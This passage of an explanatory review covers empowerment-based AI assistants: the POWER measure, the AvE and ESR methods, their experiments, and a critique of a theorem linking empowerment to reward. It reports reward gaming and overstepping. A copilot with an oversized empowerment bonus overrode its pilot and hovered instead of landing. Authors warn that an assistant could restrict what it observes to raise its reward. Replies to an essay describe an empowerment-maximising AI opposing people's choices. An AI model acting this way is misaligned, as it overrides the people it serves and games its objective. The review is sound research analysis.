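Both methods were built to measure what the agent itself can do. Even when applied to a person, reachability can miss a loss of control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can remain reachable even though other agents now decide whether it comes about. Empowerment falls in that case because the person's own actions no longer affect the outcome.

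### Average success over many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines a quantity called POWER, which is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn at random, V_R(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and γ is the discount applied to each later step. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. The formula is close to Kreps's, with reward functions in place of tastes and possible futures in place of menu items.

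The paper also proves that keeping options open tends to be the best policy. Suppose one path leads to a single final state and another to a choice of three, and each state's value is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the four states is equally likely to be the best, so the second path is better for three goals in four. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite this result in support of their method. But the second path is worse for the other goal in four, and an assistant that never asks about goals can't tell when this is the case.

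### One situation under every measure

Suppose a user will press one of two buttons tomorrow, one for X and one for Y, with the same values as before. The assistant can leave the buttons alone, disable the Y button, make the Y button deliver X′ (a near-identical copy of X), or connect both buttons to a device that picks X or Y at random. Whenever both buttons work, the assistant expects the user to be equally likely to press either one.

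The table gives reachability and attainable utility as the average loss or change over the three outcomes X, Y and X′, compared with leaving the buttons alone. Attainable utility uses one goal per outcome, and neither measure discounts for delay. For POWER, each outcome's value is a separate random number between 0 and 1, and the user keeps the outcome permanently.

| Measure | Leave both | Disable Y | Replace Y with X′ | Randomise | What the designer must supply |
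|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A list of options |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Dynamics |
| Discrete choice | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Dynamics, user's behaviour |
| Entropic choice (bits) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Dynamics, user's behaviour |
| Immediate choice (bits) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | User's behaviour |
| Reachability lost | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Dynamics, baseline |
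| Attainable utility changed | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Dynamics, baseline, list of goals |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Dynamics, distribution over goals |
| Expected best choice | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | Dynamics, distribution over tastes |
| Option value | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dynamics, distribution over tastes |

"Dynamics" means the probabilities of what follows from each action. All three of Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures give the random device the same score as a real choice. Empowerment doesn't, but it still gives the full score when Y is replaced with X′, a copy of X. POWER does too, because it draws a separate value for each outcome and so treats X and X′ as unrelated. Expected best choice and option value give no credit for the copy, since they use what X and X′ are actually worth to the user.

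The distinction between measures that need goals and measures that don't is less sharp than it appears in the last column. Krakovna and colleagues note that relative reachability is much like attainable utility with one goal for each state, so a plain average over states treats every state as an equally important goal. If a thousand states differ only in where a crate stands and two differ in whether a letter has been sent, the crate's position dominates the average. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead starts from an explicit set of possible goals and describes its measure as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

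Explicit probabilities can be wrong. If the chance that Y is worth 10 is one in ten, but the assistant assumes it is one in two, it will value keeping the option open at 2 rather than 0.4, which is five times too much. Empowerment avoids this error only because it doesn't depend on what Y is worth.

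## What happened when assistants were first trained to empower people?

Some early assistants built around another party's empowerment learned nothing from experience. They calculated it afresh at every move. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed one in 2016 for a small dungeon game, in which a player walks through rooms and fights enemies. (An NPC, or non-player character, is one that the computer controls.) They wanted a companion that could cope with games its designers had not foreseen, so they gave it no script and no goals. On each turn it took the action with the highest value of

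0.5 × E(player) + 0.3 × E(companion to player) + 0.2 × E(companion)

The first term is the player's expected empowerment after the action, and the last is the companion's. The middle term, *transfer empowerment*, is the most influence the companion's actions could have on what the player perceives.

The companion shot enemies that were about to kill the player, and it kept out of the player's way. It also followed the player down a narrow corridor, because the transfer term favoured staying where it could affect the player. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the room, since a corridor leaves it few moves.

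Guckelsberger and colleagues had to fix two problems. In many games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until its health reaches zero, so the player's empowerment didn't fall until the last hit. A companion that looked two moves ahead therefore ignored attacks on a player who could survive more than two hits. The designers fixed this by calculating empowerment as if a player at half health would fail at half of what they tried. The companion also tended to flee from the player, because it treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The designers fixed this by making it disregard actions that would probably kill it. They had to add the knowledge that injuries matter before they kill and that allies rarely shoot each other, because empowerment includes neither. They also tested the companion only in scenes they built themselves,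 with no human players.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) extended the idea to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to keep people from harm, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. A robot can't easily apply a word like "harm", so Salge and Polani proposed measures it could calculate instead. The person's empowerment roughly replaces the first law, and the robot's own empowerment roughly replaces the third. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximised it would step into the beam and let the person past.

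Transfer empowerment from the person to the robot took the place of obedience, reversing the direction used in the dungeon game. If two agents share a door, one can have full control of it only if the other has none, so a robot rewarded for its influence over a person might take control away from them. Rewarding the person's influence over the robot encourages consistency rather than obedience in the ordinary sense. A robot that always moved left when someone waved to the right would score as well as one that moved right, although the person could learn to use either.

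Salge and Polani didn't present their measures as a complete account of ethical behaviour. They pointed out that environmental laws restrict what people can do now to prevent damage later, and that a robot with a short time horizon would register only the restriction.

### A reward and a shortcut

Du and colleagues used empowerment to train an assistant and then tested it with real people, which they believed nobody had done before. Their method, AvE (for "assistance via empowerment"), rewards the assistant with

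R = R_ordinary + c × E(user)

R_ordinary covers whatever else the designer cares about, such as avoiding collisions, and the weight c sets how much the user's empowerment counts. The assistant treats the user's moves as part of how the environment changes and learns by trial and error which of its own actions lead to a higher total.

In a small grid, they estimated E(user) by simulating 1,000 sequences of actions and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the user and the movable blocks. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, had introduced this sort of sampling as a fast approximation for worlds where each action has a fixed outcome. It breaks down when positions vary continuously, because almost every simulation then has a unique outcome. For that case Du and colleagues used a cheaper proxy:

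1. From the current state, simulate N sequences of T random actions.
2. Record the final state of each one.
3. Use the variance of those final states in place of E(user).

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the proxy is high when random actions scatter the final states widely. Du and colleagues compared the proxy with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was balanced upright and low when it had little energy. The researchers left a rigorous study of the proxy to later work.

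The proxy can rank states differently from empowerment even when every action has a certain outcome. Suppose somebody can reach only the two ends of a corridor, at positions 0 and 10, and random actions take them to each end half the time. The variance of their final position is 25 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they could reach all eleven positions equally often, the variance would fall to 10 while their empowerment rose to 3.46 bits. An assistant trained on the proxy would prefer the first case.

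Randomness causes a different error. Statisticians split variance into two parts:

variance of S = variance of (average S for each A) + average of (variance of S for each A)

where S is the final position and A is the sequence of actions. The first part is the spread that comes from choosing different actions, and the second is the spread that remains when the actions are the same, which is luck. Empowerment excludes luck, while the proxy counts it in full. If luck adds the same amount in every state, it doesn't affect which state scores highest. Du and colleagues therefore assume uniform noise, and they also assume that the noise is small compared with the effects of the actions.

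A conference reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave a counterexample to the first assumption. Someone in a powered wheelchair will almost certainly reach the other side of a road if they use a pedestrian crossing, but many different things could happen if they cross through traffic. The proxy could therefore favour crossing through traffic.

### A person surrounded by blocks

In the grid experiment, a simulated person headed straight for a goal square but couldn't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could slide any block into an adjacent free square. It had the positions of the person and the blocks, but not of the goal. Each trial ended when the person reached the goal or after 1,000 steps. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials for each type of assistant. The person started either at the centre of the grid with a block on each side, or in a corner behind two blocks.

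| Assistant | Centre: success (average steps) | Corner: success (average steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% (3.30) | 92% (4.51) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.80) | 100% (5.24) |
| Variance proxy | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
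| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.10) |

The averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps in the first row come only from the half of trials that succeeded. The fairest comparison of speed uses the short, correct list, because both methods succeeded every time with it. From the centre, the person needed 2.57 steps on average with goal inference and 4.80 with empowerment.

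Goal inference failed in the trials where the assistant pushed a block onto the goal and then learned nothing from the person waiting beside it. When every square could be the goal, the assistant starts by giving nearly all of them a low probability, so it expects almost no loss from pushing a block onto one of those squares. An empowerment assistant moves the block whether or not it covers the goal, because the block limits where the person can go.

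A better model of behaviour might also have solved the problem, since a person who stops beside a block quite possibly wants the square under it. Du and colleagues report only that the goal-inferring assistant updated the likelihood of each goal after every action, and the reviewer who raised the wheelchair example asked exactly how it did so. The experiment shows that one version of goal inference can get stuck, but not that every version would.

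Inference takes fewer steps on average than empowerment only if its list of goals contains the true one at least 99.5% of the time. This threshold is based on the figures for the centre and a list of two candidates, and it counts a failure as the full 1,000 steps. If somebody stepped in to fix each failure, so that it took only 100 steps, the threshold would be 95%, and at 10 steps it would be 40%. Empowerment is therefore most useful where an unnoticed mistake about the goal causes a long delay.

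Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. An assistant could infer goals until the person got stuck and then switch to empowerment, which would move the block off the goal.

### Landing a spacecraft together

Du and colleagues ran their test with real people on Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. The assistant was a copilot that shared the controls with the player, which roboticists call *shared autonomy*. It learned to predict the total reward each command would lead to, and it let the player's command through unless the predicted reward was too far below that of the best alternative.

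The copilot received the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. Its ordinary reward still depended on landing between them, so it could learn to infer the target from those commands. A reviewer called the result a mixture of goal-directed and goal-free assistance. Du and colleagues compared it with a copilot trained in the same way without the empowerment bonus, so the experiment tests whether the bonus improves a copilot that already has some way of inferring the goal. They calculated the bonus with the variance proxy, using ten random rollouts from each state.

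They began with simulated pilots, made by impairing a program that landed successfully 58.2% of the time on its own. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
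| Steers left and right but never fires the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that often took wrong actions, which had done worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. It also raised the success rate of the pilot that did nothing. That pilot could not use extra control, so some of the benefit must come from steadier flying.

Twenty people then played the game. Each played 25 practice rounds, then 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Because practice might improve results in the second session, the researchers varied which copilot came first. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot (standard deviation 9 points) and 33% with the empowerment copilot (standard deviation 7 points). If the bonus had no effect, a difference that large would arise less than once in 10,000 such studies.

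The empowerment copilot slowed the lander and kept it upright, which gave players time to steer towards the flags. The ordinary copilot sometimes swung the lander away from where the player was heading, or let it get too fast to land safely. Du and colleagues emphasise that nobody had programmed the copilot to stabilise the lander. But they did not test a copilot with a simple bonus for flying slowly and upright, which might have worked just as well.

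Both copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with the simulated pilot that repeats its actions. Another reviewer doubted whether 50 more rounds were enough for the copilots to learn anything from a particular player. Players tended to agree that both copilots improved over time, but the players were improving too.

### Did people feel more in control?

The players also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement", the average rating was 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the copilots really felt the same, was 0.025.

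That would normally count as statistically significant, but the survey compared the copilots on seven statements. If there were no real differences and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.175 for felt control. Only one difference remained significant after the correction. Players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot had made parts of the task easier, with an average of 6.4 versus 5.55 and a corrected p-value of 0.007.

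The empowerment copilot also scored 4.5 on "The copilot often overrode useful controls from me". This was lower than the ordinary copilot's 5.35 but still above the midpoint of the scale, and the difference was again not significant after correction. Players commented that they got more stability and less control of the side thrusters. Most could work with this, and when asked which copilot they preferred, players most often expressed a strong preference for the empowerment one.

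In other shared-autonomy systems, too, performing better does not always make people feel more in control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that when 24 people picked up objects with a robot arm, more help from the robot reduced their sense of agency. It also cites an earlier experiment in which people could adjust how the system combined their commands with its own. They chose settings that performed worse than the best available, even after trying the best one. Du and colleagues' study, with 20 players, was too small to rule out a real gain in felt control, but the evidence that people landed more often is much stronger.

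### A copilot that wouldn't land

The size of the weight c was critical. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. Higher values generally made the copilot concentrate more on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered without ever landing.

The copilot earns the landing reward only once, because landing ends the game, but it earns the bonus at every step. Suppose a landing is worth 100 points, the variance in mid-air is 20, and there is no discounting. With a bonus weight of 0.001, hovering for 1,000 steps earns 20 points, so the copilot does better to land. With a weight of 0.1, the same hovering earns 2,000 points, which would easily exceed the landing reward plus a modest penalty for running out of time.

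A more accurate measure of empowerment wouldn't remove this incentive. Once the lander is down and the game is over, nothing the player does has any effect, so their empowerment is zero. The player still wants to land, and a large enough bonus for empowerment will make the assistant prevent it.

The proxy also lets the copilot collect the full bonus while the player has no influence. Under the strict definition, a player whose every command is ignored has no empowerment. But the proxy's rollouts send random commands directly to the lander, so they measure how much the thrusters could do, regardless of who is operating them. Under an exact measure, the copilot would have to let the player fly around, though it would still have a reason to prevent the landing.

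### How far the results reach

The only evidence that empowerment can beat goal inference comes from the grid experiments, which used a simulated person and one form of inference. Empowerment was more reliable than inference when the list of goals was long or wrong, but slower when the list was short and correct. In the Lunar Lander study, a rough proxy for empowerment, with a carefully chosen weight, helped real people with a difficult task. But the two copilots it compared had the same access to the player's commands, and neither had an explicit list of goals that could be wrong.

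Both tasks also suited the method. One reviewer of Du and colleagues' work pointed out that in both environments, a person who could reach more states was directly more likely to reach the goal. The grid was also small, and in later experiments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, AvE did no better than an assistant acting at random once there were more blocks or the task was a cooking game.

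## How do the contrastive methods of 2024 work, and when does empowerment imply reward?

AvE estimates a user's options by simulating random actions. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues avoid simulation by training neural networks to match the user's observed actions with what happens later. They also give a theorem that connects this measure of influence to the reward the user collects. To their knowledge, it is the first formal link between the two.

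### The influence people actually have

The assistant maximises the user's effective empowerment:

E_eff = average of Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the user's action at step t, s_t is the state at that step, and s⁺ is a later state. The average is over trajectories produced by the user's and the assistant's actual policies. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to influence at later steps. Because the sum includes those steps, the assistant has a reason to act now to give the user influence later.

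The delay before s⁺ is random. After each step, the delay ends with probability 1 − γ, and s⁺ is the state at that point. With γ = 0.9, the average delay is about ten steps, and roughly one delay in eight is longer than 20. This *geometric* delay replaces the fixed horizon T. It has no sharp cut-off, but the designer still decides how far ahead to look by choosing γ.

Unlike capacity, effective empowerment depends on the user's habits. In the hall with four doors to four rooms, a user who is equally likely to take each door has the full 2 bits over one step. A user who takes one door 90% of the time and the other three equally often has 0.63 bits.

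Myers and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the assistant helps the user reach the states they want instead of every possible state. The assistant gets no reward for clearing a door that nobody uses, but it also gets none for clearing the only door the user ever takes, because the user's action was already predictable. Ellis and colleagues point out that this kind of influence can't exceed the entropy of the user's next action. The measure therefore works best when the assistant trains with users whose goals vary between occasions and who haven't yet revealed their current goal.

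At any one step, effective empowerment is at most the capacity, because the capacity is the maximum over all patterns of choice, including the user's actual behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a one-step version "on-policy empowerment" and notes that an agent maximising it may stay in a small area where it can switch between many states.

The two measures can disagree even in environments not designed to separate them. In the random environments of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, each user had one of five goals and always took the best action for it. On average, they used 0.497 of the 0.585 bits available. Yet the same one of 50 states scored highest on both measures in only 57.8% of environments.

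### Matching actions to consequences

To calculate effective empowerment exactly, you would need the user's policy and the probability of every later state. The contrastive method estimates only a ratio:

log [P(s⁺ | s, user's action) / P(s⁺ | s)]

The log-ratio is positive if the user's action made the later state more likely than it would otherwise have seemed, and negative if the action made it less likely. Its average is the mutual information. For example, suppose two doors each lead to the wrong room 10% of the time, and the user takes each door equally often. The log-ratio is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits when the user ends up in the expected room and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits when they don't. The average is 0.53 bits, as before.

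Contrastive learning estimates such ratios by training networks to tell real pairings from mismatched ones. Myers and colleagues use three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a *representation*:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the state, the assistant's action a_R and the user's action a_H.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the state and the assistant's action, but not the user's.
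- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The methods score a pairing by multiplying the two representations entry by entry and adding up the products. This score is written φ·ψ, and a high score means the later state fits the situation well.

Training draws a batch of N situations from stored experience, each with a later state that really followed it. The networks have to pick out the right later state for each situation from the N in the batch. If f(i, j) is the score for situation i and later state j, the probability they give to the right answer is

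e^f(i,i) / Σ_j e^f(i,j)

The *InfoNCE loss* is the average negative logarithm of this probability, and training minimizes it. Myers and colleagues also train the networks in the other direction, to pick the right situation for each later state. They train in both directions once with φ and once with φ′.

With unlimited data and perfect training, the scores become

φ·ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺)] − c₁

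φ′·ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺)] − c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Training in both directions is what makes them constants. If the networks only had to pick later states, you could add any amount to all of a situation's scores without affecting the answer, and the reverse task leaves the same freedom for each later state. Only a single constant can be added without affecting either task.

The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores:

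reward = (φ − φ′)·ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R)] + constant

P(s⁺) cancels, which leaves the log-ratio for the user's action. Myers and colleagues note that the constant doesn't affect which policy is best, which is true if every episode lasts equally long. But if an episode ends when the user reaches their goal, a positive constant rewards the assistant for delaying the end, and a negative one rewards it for ending the episode sooner.

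### A batch of four

Suppose the assistant in the blocked hallway clears the boxes half the time and otherwise waits. The user is equally likely to go left for the kitchen or right for the bedroom, and stays in the hallway if the boxes are still there. A batch might contain one record of each case. The table gives the ideal scores in bits, with both constants set to zero.

| Assistant | User | Later state | φ·ψ | φ′·ψ | Reward |
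|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears | Left | Kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clears | Right | Bedroom | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Waits | Left | Hallway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waits | Right | Hallway | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the user ends up in the kitchen in a quarter of all cases. If you know that the assistant cleared the boxes and the user went left, the user is certain to end up in the kitchen, so the first score is log₂(1/0.25) = 2. If you know only that the assistant cleared the boxes, the probability is one half, so the second score is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1. The assistant earns the difference, 1 bit. In the third row, the user was sure to stay in the hallway whichever way they tried to go, so the two scores are equal and the assistant earns nothing.

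Before training, all the scores are about equal, so the networks give each right answer a probability of about one quarter. After ideal training, φ gives the right answer a probability of one in the first two records and one half in the last two, because the batch contains two identical hallways. φ′ gives it one half in every record, because the assistant's action shows whether the user got through but not which way they went.

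The loss also gives an estimate of mutual information, which is log₂ N plus the average log₂ of these probabilities. For φ the estimate is 2 + (0 + 0 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5 bits, the information that the two actions together carry about the later state. For φ′ it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the information in the assistant's action alone. The difference, 0.5 bits, is the average reward in the table.

### Why the batch limits the estimate

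A probability can't be greater than 1, so its logarithm can't be greater than 0, and the InfoNCE estimate can't be greater than log₂ N. The estimate is therefore too low whenever the true mutual information exceeds log₂ N. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the estimate is on average no higher than the true value.

The estimate can be too low well before that. In the hall with four doors and a user who takes each equally often, the true value is 2 bits. Even with perfectly trained networks, the estimate averages 0.75 bits with batches of two, 1.32 with batches of four and 1.85 with batches of sixteen. Small batches often contain the same room twice, and the networks can't match that room to the right record of the two.

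The log₂ N limit applies to the estimate of information, not to the scores. Poole and colleagues point out that the best scores are the same for any batch size, so small batches can in principle be enough to learn them. Measuring a large amount of information accurately still takes a large batch. The assistant's reward comes directly from the scores, so the limit doesn't cap it, but using the loss to report how much influence users have would understate that influence.

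### The training loop

Myers and colleagues call their method ESR, for "empowerment via successor representations". (Successor representations describe which states tend to follow the current one.) Training repeats three steps:

1. The user and the assistant act together, and the system stores what happened.
2. The three networks train on batches from the stored experience.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the difference between the scores as the reward to improve the assistant's policy.

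The networks have to keep learning because the user's influence depends on the assistant's policy, which changes in step 3. The user can learn at the same time. No step in the loop uses the user's goal.

In the block-moving grid, the assistant learned much less well when the researchers left its action out of both φ and φ′, especially with many blocks. They suggest that including the action makes the matching task less noisy. An assistant that took the most empowering action at each step, without considering later steps, did far worse than one that planned ahead with γ = 0.9. The reward for each step is noisy because it depends on a single random later state. Using a formula to average over later states worked less well, however, because the formula required the representations to follow a bell-shaped distribution.

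### A geometric picture of the wrong quantity

Myers and colleagues also describe empowerment as the size of a shape. Each of the user's actions leads to a distribution over later states, which you can picture as a point, and together these points mark out the shape. An assistant that moves a block out of the way makes the shape larger. Myers and colleagues state that the mutual information equals the distance from the user's average distribution to the furthest point, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This distance is the same quantity as the score d(a) in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

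Mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the user takes each action. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine write it this way in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Myers and colleagues cite for their picture. The largest distance equals the average only when the action probabilities achieve capacity. In the earlier stiff-door example, that happens only when the person pushes 40% of the time.

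The largest distance can be much greater than the mutual information when a user has strong habits. If a user goes to the kitchen 99% of the time and the bedroom 1% of the time, the distance for the bedroom is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but the mutual information is 0.08 bits. The picture therefore describes capacity, which depends on what the user could do, while the assistant's reward depends on what the user does. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because the training loop never uses the largest distance.

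### The theorem

Myers and colleagues state that

√E_eff ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the user's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. The number β describes how reliably the user picks good actions. Information is in *nats*, which use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. The theorem has four assumptions.

- *Goals are spread evenly over states.* Each goal divides a fixed amount of value among the states, and every way of dividing it is equally likely.
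- *Every state is reachable.* For some behaviour of the user and the assistant, every state has a positive probability of occurring later.
- *The horizon is long.* The discount γ is close enough to 1.
- *The user is noisily rational.* The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the user can expect after taking it. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, the user picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1, and 95% of the time when β = 3.

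The first assumption excludes the switchboard that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used to argue against empowerment, because none of the user's goals in that example involved the switches. If every arrangement of the switches could matter to someone, working switches would be worth a lot on average. Myers and colleagues say the argument can work for other distributions of goals, but that the objective would then generally need a correction favouring the states that are more likely to matter. To make that correction, a designer would need some of the information about goals that the method is meant to work without.

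The fourth assumption is also strong, because the user has to know what follows from each action, including how the assistant will respond. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that, 90% of the time, gives a user whichever of two goals they are pursuing. Somebody then swaps the connections, so pursuing either goal produces the other. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal the user was pursuing, but the user never gets that goal. A noisily rational user would have learned to press the other button, so the theorem doesn't cover people who haven't yet noticed the swap.

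*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the theorem to language model agents and keeps its assumptions of evenly spread goals and noisy rationality.

### A floor under reward

Rearranging the theorem gives J ≥ (e/β) × √E_eff, so effective empowerment sets a minimum for the user's average reward. More empowerment raises this minimum, but the actual reward can be anywhere above it.

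Suppose β = e, so that J is at least √E_eff. If effective empowerment is 0.25 nats with one assistant and 0.01 nats with another, the user's average reward is at least 0.5 with the first and at least 0.1 with the second. The second user could still average 0.9 while the first averages 0.6, perhaps because the second assistant guesses goals well and does the job itself. An assistant trained on empowerment would choose the first outcome anyway. A robot that knows where each person wants to go and carries them there can achieve a reward of 1 with almost no effective empowerment.

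The guarantee is also weaker for more capable users. For the same effective empowerment, increasing β from 1 to 10 cuts the guaranteed reward to a tenth. Since J is an average over goals, a person with one particular goal may get much less than the guaranteed minimum.

### Two gaps in the proof

The proof has two main steps. First, the direct effects of an action eventually fade, so in the very long run an action carries information about the future only through what it reveals about the user's goal. It therefore carries no more information about the future than about the goal. Second, a noisily rational user's actions reveal a goal only if some actions serve it better than others. If the actions reveal a lot about the goal, the user must be doing well at achieving it.

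The first step requires more than reachability. Suppose the four doors lock behind the user, who then stays permanently in the room they chose. Every room is reachable, so the assumption holds as written. But the effect of the choice never wears off, and with a long horizon the effective empowerment approaches 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, the square root of which is 1.18. If β = 1, the right-hand side of the theorem is at most 1/e, or 0.37, so the inequality is false. The argument requires an environment where the effects of every choice wear off, but people may most want help with choices that have lasting effects.

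The second step starts from the correct result that a noisily rational user's choice carries at most (β/e)² nats of information about their goal. The proof then lowers this limit by multiplying it by the square of the user's average reward, which is at most 1, but gives no valid reason for doing so. Suppose one of four options is worth 1 to the user, the others are worth 0, and β = 1. The user picks the right option 48% of the time, and the choice carries 0.118 nats about which one is right. That is below the first limit of 0.135 but above the second limit of 0.031. The information also exceeds the second limit, though by less, when goals are spread evenly, as the theorem assumes.

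A weaker link between information and reward does hold for a single choice. The information the choice carries about the goal is at most β times the amount by which the user's expected reward exceeds what they would get by choosing at random. In the same example, that limit is 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225. So when a noisily rational user's choices reveal their goals, the user does better than chance, but the theorem's stronger formula does not follow.

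### Blocks and kitchens

The experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem, because they measure how well users did. Myers and colleagues first used Du and colleagues' block-moving grid, which had two blocks, and added versions with five, seven and ten. They averaged the results over 20 training runs.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up with similar rewards, but ESR took longer to learn. In the harder versions, ESR did significantly better, while AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random. Two methods that estimated the user's goal or reward also failed on everything but the easiest version, even though one had a model of how the grid worked. ESR needed a lot of training, and with ten blocks the training curves extend to about 1.5 million steps.

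The second test used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to pass each other ingredients and dishes. The simulated user was a program trained to imitate recorded players. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
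| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen, but the other methods were weak. Reward inference did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in Cramped Room, where AvE hindered the user so badly that they scored almost nothing. ESR's lead over the random assistant is more informative, at 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. No assistant was trained on the game's actual score, so the results don't show how much of the possible benefit ESR achieved.

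They do show that a measure with no information about the recipe can produce useful help. In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the user put an onion in a pot, and then added another to the same pot. An assistant trying to finish a dish quickly might instead have filled a second pot that was nearly full. Following the user's lead made the user's choice of pot matter more.

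Both tests used simulated users, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. They also acknowledge that the assistant has to learn by trial and error alongside the person it is helping. It has to know which actions the user took, which can be hard to observe outside a game. The method also assumes that the user and the assistant have the same view of the state. They warn that an assistant that can restrict what it observes may learn to increase its reward that way instead of by helping.

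The main risk they see is that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. Having a child leaves a family with far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason. The method also doesn't specify whose empowerment to maximise, and reversing the sign of the reward would train an assistant to take influence away from someone.

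## Can more options leave people worse off, and can the measure be repaired?

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes a family whose holiday choices shrink when they have a child. This example is a problem for the view that more empowerment is always better. Cannell (2022) comes close to this view in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us."

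More health, money and knowledge help with almost any goal. Cannell argues that the further ahead you plan, the more the best plans for different goals resemble one another, because they all begin by gaining the means to do more. So whatever your goals were, you would want an AI to increase your power if it looked far enough ahead. Such an AI would also avoid locking in your present values, which may change.

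Charlie Steiner, replying to the essay, objected that people want power in order to use it. An AI that maximised only your power would oppose your spending it, and might try to turn you into somebody who didn't want to spend it. Planning further ahead doesn't solve this problem. Suppose your savings grow by 5% a year, every pound you spend brings the same benefit, and you value next year's spending at 96% of this year's. Waiting a year is slightly better than spending now, since 1.05 × 0.96 is 1.008. The same is true every year, so if you always take the better option, you never spend anything. Your plan and the AI's do converge, as Cannell predicts, but you never benefit from your savings.

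Other replies described people who give up options on purpose, such as a tourist on a deep-sea submarine trip or a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree. One commenter imagined deciding to die after living 500 years. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted only to her empowerment would never want her to give up, and he thought a perfectly aligned AI would prevent suicide too.

Another commenter cited Du and colleagues' copilot, which hovered instead of landing when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell answered that the game was too short to be a fair test, and that a far-sighted copilot would land if the fuel could run out and the pilot had years of life ahead. That seems right about landing, which leads to more options later, but the argument doesn't help with choices that permanently reduce options.

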